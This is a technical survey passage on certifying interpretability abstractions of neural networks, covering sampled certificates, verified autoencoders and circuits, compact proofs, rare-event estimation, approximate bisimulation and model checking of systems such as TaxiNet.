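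People who care only about prediction can point out that each of these failures shows up in some further test, such as a new input, a new set of names or a deletion. They can therefore treat a claim about mechanism as a claim about a wider D and Π, where the tester can also certify agreement. This is a good reason to add such tests. For the carry variable, a tester could run the same 1,000 sums with and without the two coordinates and count how many answers change from right to wrong.

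The opposing view is that there is always another test to run, and that people want explanations mainly for situations they can't test. A doctor who knows how a drug works can predict some of its effects on patients unlike those in the trial. An abstraction map supports such predictions only with an added assumption about how the network computes, and the confidence level 1−δ doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is false.

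## What can be done when failures are too rare to find by sampling?

Certifying R ≤ 10⁻⁶ by sampling takes about three million tests without a failure, and the certificate still doesn't limit the error on the worst input. If all 10⁷⁷ possible swaps for a pair of digit images are equally likely, a disagreement rate of 10⁻⁶ means the network and the high-level model differ on 10⁷¹ swaps.

A proof can cover every case in a region. If f is the network, g the simpler model and B a set of inputs, the proof shows that

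|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ γ for every x in B.

This statement has no failure probability and doesn't depend on D, and one counterexample refutes it. A certificate can hold despite counterexamples, as long as their probability under D × Π is at most ε. Neither guarantee implies the other, because inputs from D may hardly ever fall in B. For example, B might contain all images that differ from a given handwritten digit by at most 1% of the brightness range at every pixel. A digit written by another person would almost always fall outside B.

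### How a verifier bounds a difference

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. Exact answers can take exponentially long, so verifiers for larger networks use reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every possible output but may also include outputs the network can't produce.

The verifier pushes the set through the network one layer at a time. Linear layers cause no loss of precision if the set has a suitable shape. The verifier replaces each nonlinear unit with a straight line plus an error band. For instance, if z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is within 0.25 of the line 0.5z + 0.25.

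A verifier comparing two networks has to account for both receiving the same input. Suppose one network returns x and the other 0.9x, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each output separately would allow a difference of up to 1.9. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, which is never larger than 0.1.

If the computed set exceeds the limits, there may be a real counterexample, or the set may just be too loose. So researchers also search for bad inputs by gradient descent. The largest difference they find is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the verifier gives an upper bound.

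### Replacement networks for language models

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified two kinds of networks used to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the activations from that list. A transcoder uses such features to approximate an MLP block. Each feature gets a label based on the texts that activate it, so the active features serve as an interpretation.

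An autoencoder is γ-equivalent to the model on a set of activation vectors if, for every vector in the set, no coordinate of the rebuilt vector differs from the original by more than γ. For a transcoder, the definition compares its output with the MLP block's. (Ladner and Althoff write δ, but that letter already stands for the failure probability.)

They built each set from a Wikipedia sentence by recording the activations at one word while varying the text before it, then taking the smallest box that contained all the recorded vectors. They then searched each box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20. The table shows the remaining overlap, averaged over layers and calculated as for resampled circuits.

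| Model and replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

At an overlap of 0.37, two lists of 20 share about 11 features. At 0.13, they share four or five.

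These figures may exaggerate the effect of paraphrasing, because a box also contains vectors that no paraphrase produces. In one example, the paraphrase changed "someone" to "somebody" in a request about how someone could culture a sample. Features for cell biology and mold growth dropped out of the top eight, but this happened at a point that the search found inside the box, which may not match any real sentence. Some of the change may also come from the language model itself, since GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases.

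For GPT-2's autoencoders, the certified γ was below 1 at layer 1 and much higher in later layers. The largest difference that the search found also rose, so loose verification can't fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set that the verifier computes. The certified γ fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But the bound was still large. With the default penalty, the median γ was 50.5 for boxes with a median radius of 0.69, and γ was above 872 for a quarter of the sentences.

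The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It computes the lowest value the feature can take in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 could, the feature always stays. Only two or three of the original 20 features passed this check. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the language model's own sensitivity to paraphrases. Even a perfect score would not show that the labels are correct, since an autoencoder can rebuild every vector exactly from features that people have mislabeled.

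Each proof covers one layer and one box. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every vector in one layer's box ends up inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Propagating a set of inputs through all the layers would avoid the problem, but the bounds on the set often become too loose to be useful.

The certified bound is also loose within a single layer when the autoencoder is harder to verify. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest. With full rephrasing, the verifier could determine in advance whether a feature would be kept or dropped for only a few dozen of the 131,072. The median certified γ at layer 1 was 1.9, about ten times the largest difference the search found.

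### Circuits that hold throughout a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a verifier to find circuits in image networks. The search starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time by setting it to zero. Before each removal, the verifier runs the full network and the remaining circuit side by side on a shared input. The search removes the component only if the verifier can prove that their outputs stay close for every image in small regions around three chosen images.

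An ordinary search checks only the three images themselves. The table compares the two.

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit: size | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Proven circuit: size | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
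| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The low percentages depend heavily on the criterion. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2.0 of the network's score. That doesn't guarantee the same answer, because another class could still score higher. 73% of the ordinary digit circuits met a criterion based on the margin between the top two classes.

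Larger regions also make the circuits less useful as explanations. When the allowed change per pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the proven digit circuits grew from 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons.

Another guarantee covers the values of the removed components. The verifier allows every combination of values that they take when the network runs on any image in a region, instead of fixing them at zero. This is a worst-case interchange intervention on the removed components. Only 58% of the digit circuits found by setting these components to zero passed this test. Finding a circuit with a proof took about 12 minutes for digits and 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

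The method can also prove that a circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of four senses. The weakest requires that at least one component is indispensable, and the second that every component is. But two components can sometimes be removed together even if neither can be removed alone. Suppose a circuit combines x₂ with two copies of x₁ by exclusive or, so that the copies cancel and the output is x₂. Deleting one copy breaks the circuit, but deleting both leaves it correct. The third sense therefore requires that no group of components can be removed, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network.

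Removing components one at a time achieves the group guarantee if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The paper proves this for circuits that satisfy both region guarantees, provided that any mixture of natural partial activations is itself natural. Grant and colleagues' disc example shows that a network may not meet this requirement on mixtures.

To find the smallest circuit, the method collects small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower bound on circuit size.

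The four networks have between about 10,000 and 270,000 parameters, judging by their layer sizes, while GPT-2 small has 124 million. Each circuit also applies only near its own three images, so 100 sets of images produce 100 circuits rather than one explanation of the network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network, which general-purpose verifiers don't use, can shorten a proof about the network's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could also compute each transformer's exact accuracy.

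The models give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copy the number they attend to. One proof uses the structure of the attention layer to show that a model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three distinct numbers, so it checks only those simpler inputs. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

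| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to a useful proof. In the model Gross and colleagues studied, one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes almost all of the matrix that determines attention. But when they simplified each of the matrices that produce this matrix and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to be useful.

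Like a certificate, a compact proof bounds an average over a distribution, here the uniform one, but it has no failure probability. The 95.3% proof establishes an error rate of at most 4.7%. Sampling is far easier at this tolerance, since 63 tests without an error certify the same bound at 95% confidence.

Later work used proofs to judge explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of the same networks into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than the others did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the nonlinear layers of networks that do modular addition. Earlier accounts had left these layers unexplained or described them only by listing every input.

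All these proofs required a person to write an argument for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic procedure based on a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. If eₗ is the error bound at layer l, then

eₗ ≤ Kₗ·eₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can amplify a difference and tₗ is the new error at that layer. With K = 2 throughout, an early error counts 1,024 times after ten layers. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model but useless for the full model.

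### Estimating very small probabilities

A tester without a proof may still be able to estimate how rare the failures are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when that probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Plain sampling then almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

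One approach is importance sampling, which directs the search toward failures and weights the results to correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a language model's activations to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. It then draws 1,000 answers per request from the altered model and weights them to estimate the original model's behavior. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling.

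The altered model may almost never produce some kinds of failure, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and the altered model almost never produces the second. The estimate will usually be close to 10⁻⁶, half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Very occasionally, the sample will include a failure of the second kind, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

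Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely stages. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ might have six stages, each reached by a tenth of the samples that reached the one before. The sampler copies the samples that reach a stage, varies the copies and measures how many reach the next. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for generated text. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort to unfinished answers whose activations suggest that a failure is likely.

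Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to activations in transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a given token would get the highest score, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs, so a reference value of 10⁻⁹ is based on only about four occurrences.

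Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the target token, so it estimated the probability as zero. An older method, which recombines parts of different activation vectors as if they were independent, gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was the most accurate overall, but its errors varied more between tokens. Some of its estimates were far too low because it assumes a particular distribution of activations, and real activations had different tails. The older method scored best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A safety case would need that kind of scoring, because an underestimate hides a risk.

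These studies measured bad or unusual outputs, not disagreement with a high-level model. Splitting could be adapted to measure disagreement by tracking the margin between the network's score for the high-level model's answer and its highest score for any other answer. The network and the high-level model disagree when this margin falls below zero. The result would still be an estimate, without the upper bound at confidence 1−δ that a certificate requires.

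In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's expected output without sampling. They describe the distribution of activations by its means, its covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far it is from Gaussian, and calculate how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this was in some cases over 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, and their theorem bounds only the average error over random networks, so the error for a particular network could be much larger.

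### Proofs and samples compared

| Method | Result | Main assumption | Scale reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled certificate | R ≤ ε with confidence 1−δ | Tests are a random sample from D × Π | Any network that is fast enough to run repeatedly | About 3/ε clean tests at 95% confidence |
| Verified replacement network | Difference of at most γ throughout a box | The box contains the relevant activations | Single layers of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | About 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer |
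| Verified circuit | Output difference within a tolerance throughout a region | The region contains the relevant inputs | About 270,000 parameters | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit |
| Compact proof | Lower bound on average accuracy | D is known exactly | One-layer transformers | Little computation, but a new argument for each task |
| Rare-event estimate | Estimate without a guaranteed upper bound | The sampler reaches every important kind of failure | Full-size language models | For example, 1,000 samples per request |

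A tester can reduce the number of tests needed by combining sampling with a proof. Suppose a proof rules out disagreement in a region that contains 90% of the probability under D × Π. R is then a tenth of the disagreement rate outside the region, so certifying R ≤ 10⁻⁶ takes about 300,000 clean tests drawn from outside it instead of three million drawn from all of D × Π. The saving depends on how much probability the region contains. It would be very small for the regions in the two 2026 verification studies, because they surround individual sentences or images and a new input would almost never fall inside one.

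## How do small disagreements add up over many steps?

The certificates so far mostly concern one run of a network on one input. Many networks run repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input. A language model, for example, generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An engineer who verifies such a network by checking its high-level model needs to know how likely the network and the high-level model are to agree at all k steps.

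### The first disagreement

Start the real system and the high-level model in matching states. As long as they make the same choice at every step, they stay in matching states, so they can only come apart at a first disagreement. The probability that the first disagreement happens at step t is at most the probability of any disagreement at step t. Adding these up gives

P(any disagreement in k steps) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k,

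where r_t is the probability that, at step t of a real run, the network's choice differs from the high-level model's choice in the matching state. The steps don't have to be independent. But the states must come from real runs, so a certificate for human-written text doesn't bound these probabilities for a language model that reads its own text.

If the probability of disagreement is at most ε in every state, whatever happened before, then the probability of k agreements in a row is at least (1−ε)ᵏ, and the probability of any disagreement in those k steps is at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵏ.

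| Steps k | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A map that is wrong once in 1,000 steps may go wrong in most runs of 1,000 steps. Keeping the risk per run at 1% requires a per-step error rate ε of about 10⁻⁵. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence by sampling single steps takes about 300,000 samples with no disagreements.

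The tester can also treat a whole run as one test. If 299 independent runs of 1,000 steps contain no disagreement, then at most 1% of such runs contain one, with 95% confidence. This takes 299,000 steps, about as many as before, but the steps within a run don't have to be independent. The result applies to runs of that length from the same distribution of starting states.

Both approaches assume the worst about what happens after a disagreement, but some systems recover. If the state depends only on the last ten steps, the chance that the real system and the model are in different states at any given time is at most 10ε, however long they have been running. This bound doesn't help if the first mistake can cause an accident.

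### Approximate bisimulation

In a random environment, even a perfect high-level model can only give the probabilities of the next state. The argument still works if ε is the largest total variation distance between the real and modeled probabilities, because two distributions at distance ε can always be sampled together so that the results match with probability 1−ε.

Computer scientists study this situation with Markov chains, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label, such as "safe" or "failed", and the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. They are ε-bisimilar if they have the same label and their next states can be paired so that, with probability at least 1−ε, the pair is again ε-bisimilar.

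*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves that, for any set of label sequences of length k, the probabilities from two ε-bisimilar states differ by at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵏ. The bound can't be improved, because some ε-bisimilar states differ by exactly this much. For example, a working lamp that burns out each day with probability ε is ε-bisimilar to a working lamp that never burns out. The probability of burning out within k days is 1 − (1−ε)ᵏ for the first lamp and zero for the second.

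The lamps also show why the time limit matters. However small ε is, the first lamp is certain to burn out eventually and the second never will. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) traces this problem to pairs of ε-bisimilar states in which only one can reach the goal. So a small error per step gives no general bound on the probability that something ever happens.

The converse of the theorem fails, because two systems can produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities and still not be ε-bisimilar for any ε below 1/2. Suppose one machine tosses a coin now and reveals the result later, while another tosses the coin just before revealing it. An observer sees heads half the time with either machine. But before the reveal, the result is already fixed in the first machine and not in the second, so their next steps have different probabilities. A high-level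 model can therefore fail a step-by-step comparison and still give every observable sequence the correct probability.

For a finite Markov chain, a program can compute the largest ε-bisimulation in time that grows at most as the seventh power of the number of states. The program needs all the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown for a neural network in a realistic environment. A tester therefore has to estimate the error from samples, and the average error is the easiest to estimate this way.

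### When the average hides the dangerous state

Let ξ(s) be the long-run share of steps that the system spends in state s, and e(s) the probability of a disagreement there. A certificate based on random steps bounds the average, Σ ξ(s)·e(s) ≤ ε. For a single state, this implies only

e(s) ≤ ε/ξ(s).

If the system spends one step in 1,000 in some state and ε is 0.001, the network may disagree with the model every time the system is in that state.

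Suppose a network controls a machine that is normally in a safe state and moves to a warning state with probability 0.001 per step. In the high-level model, the network responds to the warning by closing a valve, and the machine returns to the safe state. The real network never closes the valve, so the machine fails and an operator restarts it. The network and the model agree in every other state.

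| Quantity | High-level model | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement per step | – | just under 0.1% |
| Failure within 1,000 steps of normal operation | 0% | 63% |
| Failure after a warning | 0% | 100% |

The certificate R ≤ 0.001 is true here, and the proof that the model never fails is also correct. A tester who checks 299 independent random steps has a 74% chance of finding no disagreement.

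If a run starts from the long-run distribution, each step has the average probability ε of disagreement, so the sum bound still limits the probability of any disagreement in k steps to kε. The slightly tighter bound 1 − (1−ε)ᵏ no longer holds. For example, a machine that cycles through 1,000 states and errs in one of them has an average error of 0.001, but every run of 1,000 steps contains a disagreement. The average also gives no useful bound for a run that starts in the warning state, or for a new environment where warnings are common.

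If the tester can start the system in any state, testing each high-level state separately solves the problem in this example, because the first test in the warning state fails. But if the high-level model has 1,000 states, certifying an error of at most 1% in every state with a union bound requires 986 tests per state, all without failures, or nearly a million tests in total. Even then, each result is an average over the real states that the map sends to that high-level state.

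### A learned model with an error bound

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, developed a bound of this average kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The result of training is a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. Their method takes a trained policy in a continuous, possibly unknown environment and learns three things from its runs:

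- a map φ from real states to a finite set of "latent" states
- a small model that gives the probability of moving from one latent state to another after each action
- a simplified policy that chooses actions from the latent state alone.

The simplified policy can act in the real environment, with φ translating each state, and also in the small model, where a program can compute exact probabilities. The guarantee compares these two uses of the simplified policy and doesn't cover the original policy.

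The transition loss L measures the average error per step. For each real state and action, the error is the total variation distance between the distribution of the next latent state in the real environment and its distribution in the small model. L averages this error over ξ, the long-run distribution of the simplified policy in the real environment.

The bound concerns discounted reachability, which counts reaching a goal after t steps as γᵗ instead of 1, for some discount factor γ below 1. The discounted value equals the ordinary probability of reaching the goal if the run has a 1−γ chance of ending before each step. Such a run lasts γ/(1−γ) steps on average, or 99 steps for γ = 0.99.

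Let Δ be the average difference between the real discounted probability and the model's. In one step, the wrong transition probabilities add at most L to the average difference, because all the values lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the difference comes from the next state. Since ξ is the long-run distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so that part is again Δ on average. Both parts are discounted, and therefore

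Δ ≤ γ·(L + Δ), which gives Δ ≤ γL/(1−γ).

This is the sum of the errors per step again, with the expected length of the run in place of k.

| Discount factor γ | Average length of run | L = 0.01 | L = 0.001 | L = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 99 steps | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 999 steps | no information | 0.999 | 0.0999 |

With L = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99, which barely constrains a probability. With L = 0.001, it is 0.099, so if the model's failure probability is 2%, the real one could be about 12%. Even this holds only on average over starting states. If the distance were at most 0.01 in every state instead of on average, the argument from the first disagreement would give a bound of 0.50 instead of 0.99. As γ approaches 1, discounted reachability approaches ordinary reachability and the bound grows without limit,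 as it must, given the lamp example.

Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference between two real states that φ sends to the same latent state. That bound multiplies γL/(1−γ) by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂). In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability zero, which makes the bound infinite.

The theory rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the system is ergodic, meaning its long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it starts. Tasks that restart after each episode generally satisfy this. If a failed machine stayed broken forever, ξ would put all its weight on the broken state, so L would not measure any error made before the failure.

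The second assumption is that φ preserves the labels that matter for the property, such as "unsafe angle". The method guarantees this by computing the labels with a known function and copying them into the latent state. An abstraction map that decodes the labels from a network's activations lacks this guarantee, so the tester would also have to bound the decoder's error.

### Estimating the loss from one run

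A single run shows only one next state for each visited state, which isn't enough to measure the distance between two distributions. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L. At each step, they take one minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next, and they average these values over the run.

This upper bound can be large for a perfect model. If two latent states are equally likely to come next and the model has both probabilities right, L is 0 but the estimate is about 0.5. The estimate can also be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. If the real probabilities are 70% and 30%, the correct model scores 0.42, while a model that always predicts the more likely state scores 0.30. The estimate can fall to 0.001 only if the most likely next state has a probability of at least 99.9% on average. A simulator that can repeat a step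 many times from the same state would allow a better estimate.

The number of steps comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples. The two losses in the paper (the other concerns rewards) each need a two-sided bound, so a margin of 0.01 with δ = 0.005 takes ln(4/0.005)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 33,400 steps. But successive steps of one run are not independent. The proof's one-sentence justification is that each step can count as an independent draw from ξ "in the limit" because the system is ergodic, yet the proof then applies the inequality to a finite run.

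That step is a gap in the proof, because the average over a run of an ergodic system converges to L but may do so very slowly. For example, an environment might switch between two regimes with probability 1 in 100,000 per step. If the loss is 0 in the first regime and 0.2 in the second, L is 0.1. A run of 33,400 steps has a 36% chance of staying in the first regime throughout. The estimate is then 0, so the error exceeds the stated margin of 0.01 far more often than the 0.5% of the time that the guarantee allows.

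Counting independent episodes instead of steps would close the gap but widen the margin of error. If every episode lasts 200 steps, 33,400 steps contain only 167 episodes, and the margin grows from 0.01 to 0.14. To keep the margin at 0.01, a tester could instead take one random step from each of 33,400 separate episodes.

### What the experiments found

The 2021 experiments used five standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with 512 to 65,536 latent states. The simplified policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original ones. For most of the trained models, the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper describes these estimates as upper bounds on the difference between the real and modeled values, but its theorem multiplies them by γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99.

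Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, changed the training to reduce the transition loss directly. The new method produced simplified policies up to ten times faster and generally gave better models. They then used the models to compute the discounted probability of failures such as reaching an unsafe angle or not reaching the goal before the episode ends. The last column of the table applies the bound γL/(1−γ) to their estimates.

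| Task | Latent states | Estimated upper bound on L | Failure probability in the model (γ = 0.99) | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

An error bound above 1 is useless for a probability, so these results don't certify any of the failure probabilities. For CartPole, the loss would have to be more than 1,000 times smaller to bring the bound down to the model's failure probability. The models' actual errors may still be far below these bounds, since part of the estimated loss comes from randomness in the transitions.

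The paper also explains why some of the earlier models were poor. The 2021 method described each latent state by several bits and predicted each bit separately. Suppose the next state is "goal" with probability 1/2 and one of two unsafe states with probability 1/4 each. If a model gets each bit's probability right but treats the bits as independent, it gives "goal" a probability of only 3/16 and assigns some probability to impossible states that are both goal and unsafe. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.56. An abstraction map with several high-level variables has the same risk, because accurate probabilities for each variable don't guarantee accurate probabilities for their combinations.

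In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a longer task, in which an agent has to cross a grid of rooms while avoiding moving opponents. They trained four policies, one for leaving a room in each direction, and then computed a plan for which policy to use in each room.

The error bound for the actual start of an episode, rather than for an average over all states, is L/((1−γ)·ξ(reset)), where L is the loss and 1/ξ(reset) is the average episode length. With episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires L ≤ 0.00001. The estimated losses of the four policies were 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.78.

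The proof again applies Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, to a single run. The paper mentions algorithms that draw exact samples from the long-run distribution, and independent samples from these would solve the problem. The proof also contains an algebra error, replacing exp(−2Tε²η²) with exp(−2Tε²)·exp(η²), where T is the number of steps, ε the margin and η a lower bound on ξ(reset). With the error corrected, the argument requires about 1/η² times as many steps, or 40,000 times as many if an episode can last up to 200 steps.

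This study also measured how well the model's predictions held in the real environment, using 30 runs per estimate.

| Rooms | Lives | Success rate, measured | Discounted success, predicted | Discounted success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

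The predicted discounted values are between about 2 and 760 times too high, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones. In the second row, 70% of runs succeeded but the measured discounted value was only 0.010, so the successful runs must have taken more than 400 steps on average. The model must therefore be badly wrong about how long success takes, how often it happens, or both. The controllers did succeed in the smaller grids, where ordinary deep reinforcement learning failed to learn the task.

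One difficulty is that the plan changes which states the agent encounters. During training, each room had its own distribution of starting positions, but in use, the plan and the other rooms' policies determine how the agent enters a room. In the worst case, training loss is unrelated to loss in use. The paper proves a bound that connects the two if training covers all the entry states, but the bound includes a factor equal to the largest ratio between the two entry distributions, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.01 and 10,000 states, that factor exceeds 10⁴³.

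### Transition loss and interchange intervention accuracy

The transition loss and IIA both use a map to compare a complicated system with a simple model. IIA tests the inside of a network during a single pass by swapping activations. The transition loss describes how the policy and the environment behave together in normal operation, without any swaps. In the work on latent models, the map φ takes the state of the environment as input, not the activations of the policy network.

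A low loss is therefore no evidence about the mechanism inside the network. But the loss measures errors in the whole latent state at every step, whereas IIA usually measures only the output. The loss also includes errors about the environment, which no test of the network alone can detect.

An engineer with an abstraction map for a policy network needs both kinds of evidence to reason about long runs. Let R₀ be the share of steps in real runs at which the network and the high-level model choose different actions without any intervention. Let E be the average error in the modeled transition probabilities when they choose the same action. The triangle inequality then gives

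L ≤ R₀ + E.

If R₀ and E are both at most 0.0005, then L is at most 0.001 and the average error at γ = 0.99 is at most 0.099. Certifying this bound on R₀ at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 clean steps from independent runs. Bounding E is harder because it requires either a known environment or a better way to estimate the distance between distributions.

Changing a variable inside the network, for example at the tenth step, can lead the system into states it rarely visits on its own, where neither R₀ nor L gives a useful bound. To certify predictions about such changes, the tester would have to make the change at that step, run both systems to the end, and count the whole run as one test.

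## Can a probabilistic model checker use the certificate?

A certificate can supply the transition probabilities that a model checker needs, but only if it bounds the disagreement in every state of the high-level model, not just on average. No published system appears to feed an interpretability certificate into a model checker. However, engineers already model-check systems that contain neural networks, using probabilities estimated from test data, and an abstraction map would raise the same problems.

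### From transition probabilities to a failure probability

A probabilistic model checker takes in a Markov model and a property. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines the simplest such model, a discrete-time Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities in which each row adds up to 1, and labels for the basic facts that hold in each state. The user writes the property in a temporal logic such as PCTL. For example, the query

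P=? [F failed]

asks for the probability that the chain eventually reaches a state with the label "failed".

For a limited number of steps, the program can work backward. Let vₖ(s) be the probability of failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a failed state. Otherwise v₀(s) = 0 and

vₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′)·vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For an unlimited number of steps, the program solves a system of linear equations instead. Apart from rounding, the answer is exactly right for the chain. Whether it is right for the real system depends on the transition probabilities.

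### Replacing a camera and a network with a table

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along taxiways. It estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the center line from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Verifying the network directly would require a model of every image the camera might take.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. The plane fails if it strays more than 8 meters from the center line or turns more than 35 degrees. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often each true value led to each estimate. These are the counts for the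 heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Combining the two tables of estimates with the controller's rules gives the transition probabilities. A plane that is on the center line and heading straight should continue straight. According to the published model, the controller steers it straight with probability 61%, left with 12% and right with 27%. After a right turn, the plane is right of the center line and heading right, and a second right turn would exceed the angle limit. The controller makes that second turn with probability 3.7%. The probability of a heading failure within the first two moves is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

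PRISM does this calculation for every state and step. For one of the models, analyzing the property of leaving the taxiway over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. The analysis is fast because the size of the table depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the number of parameters in the network.

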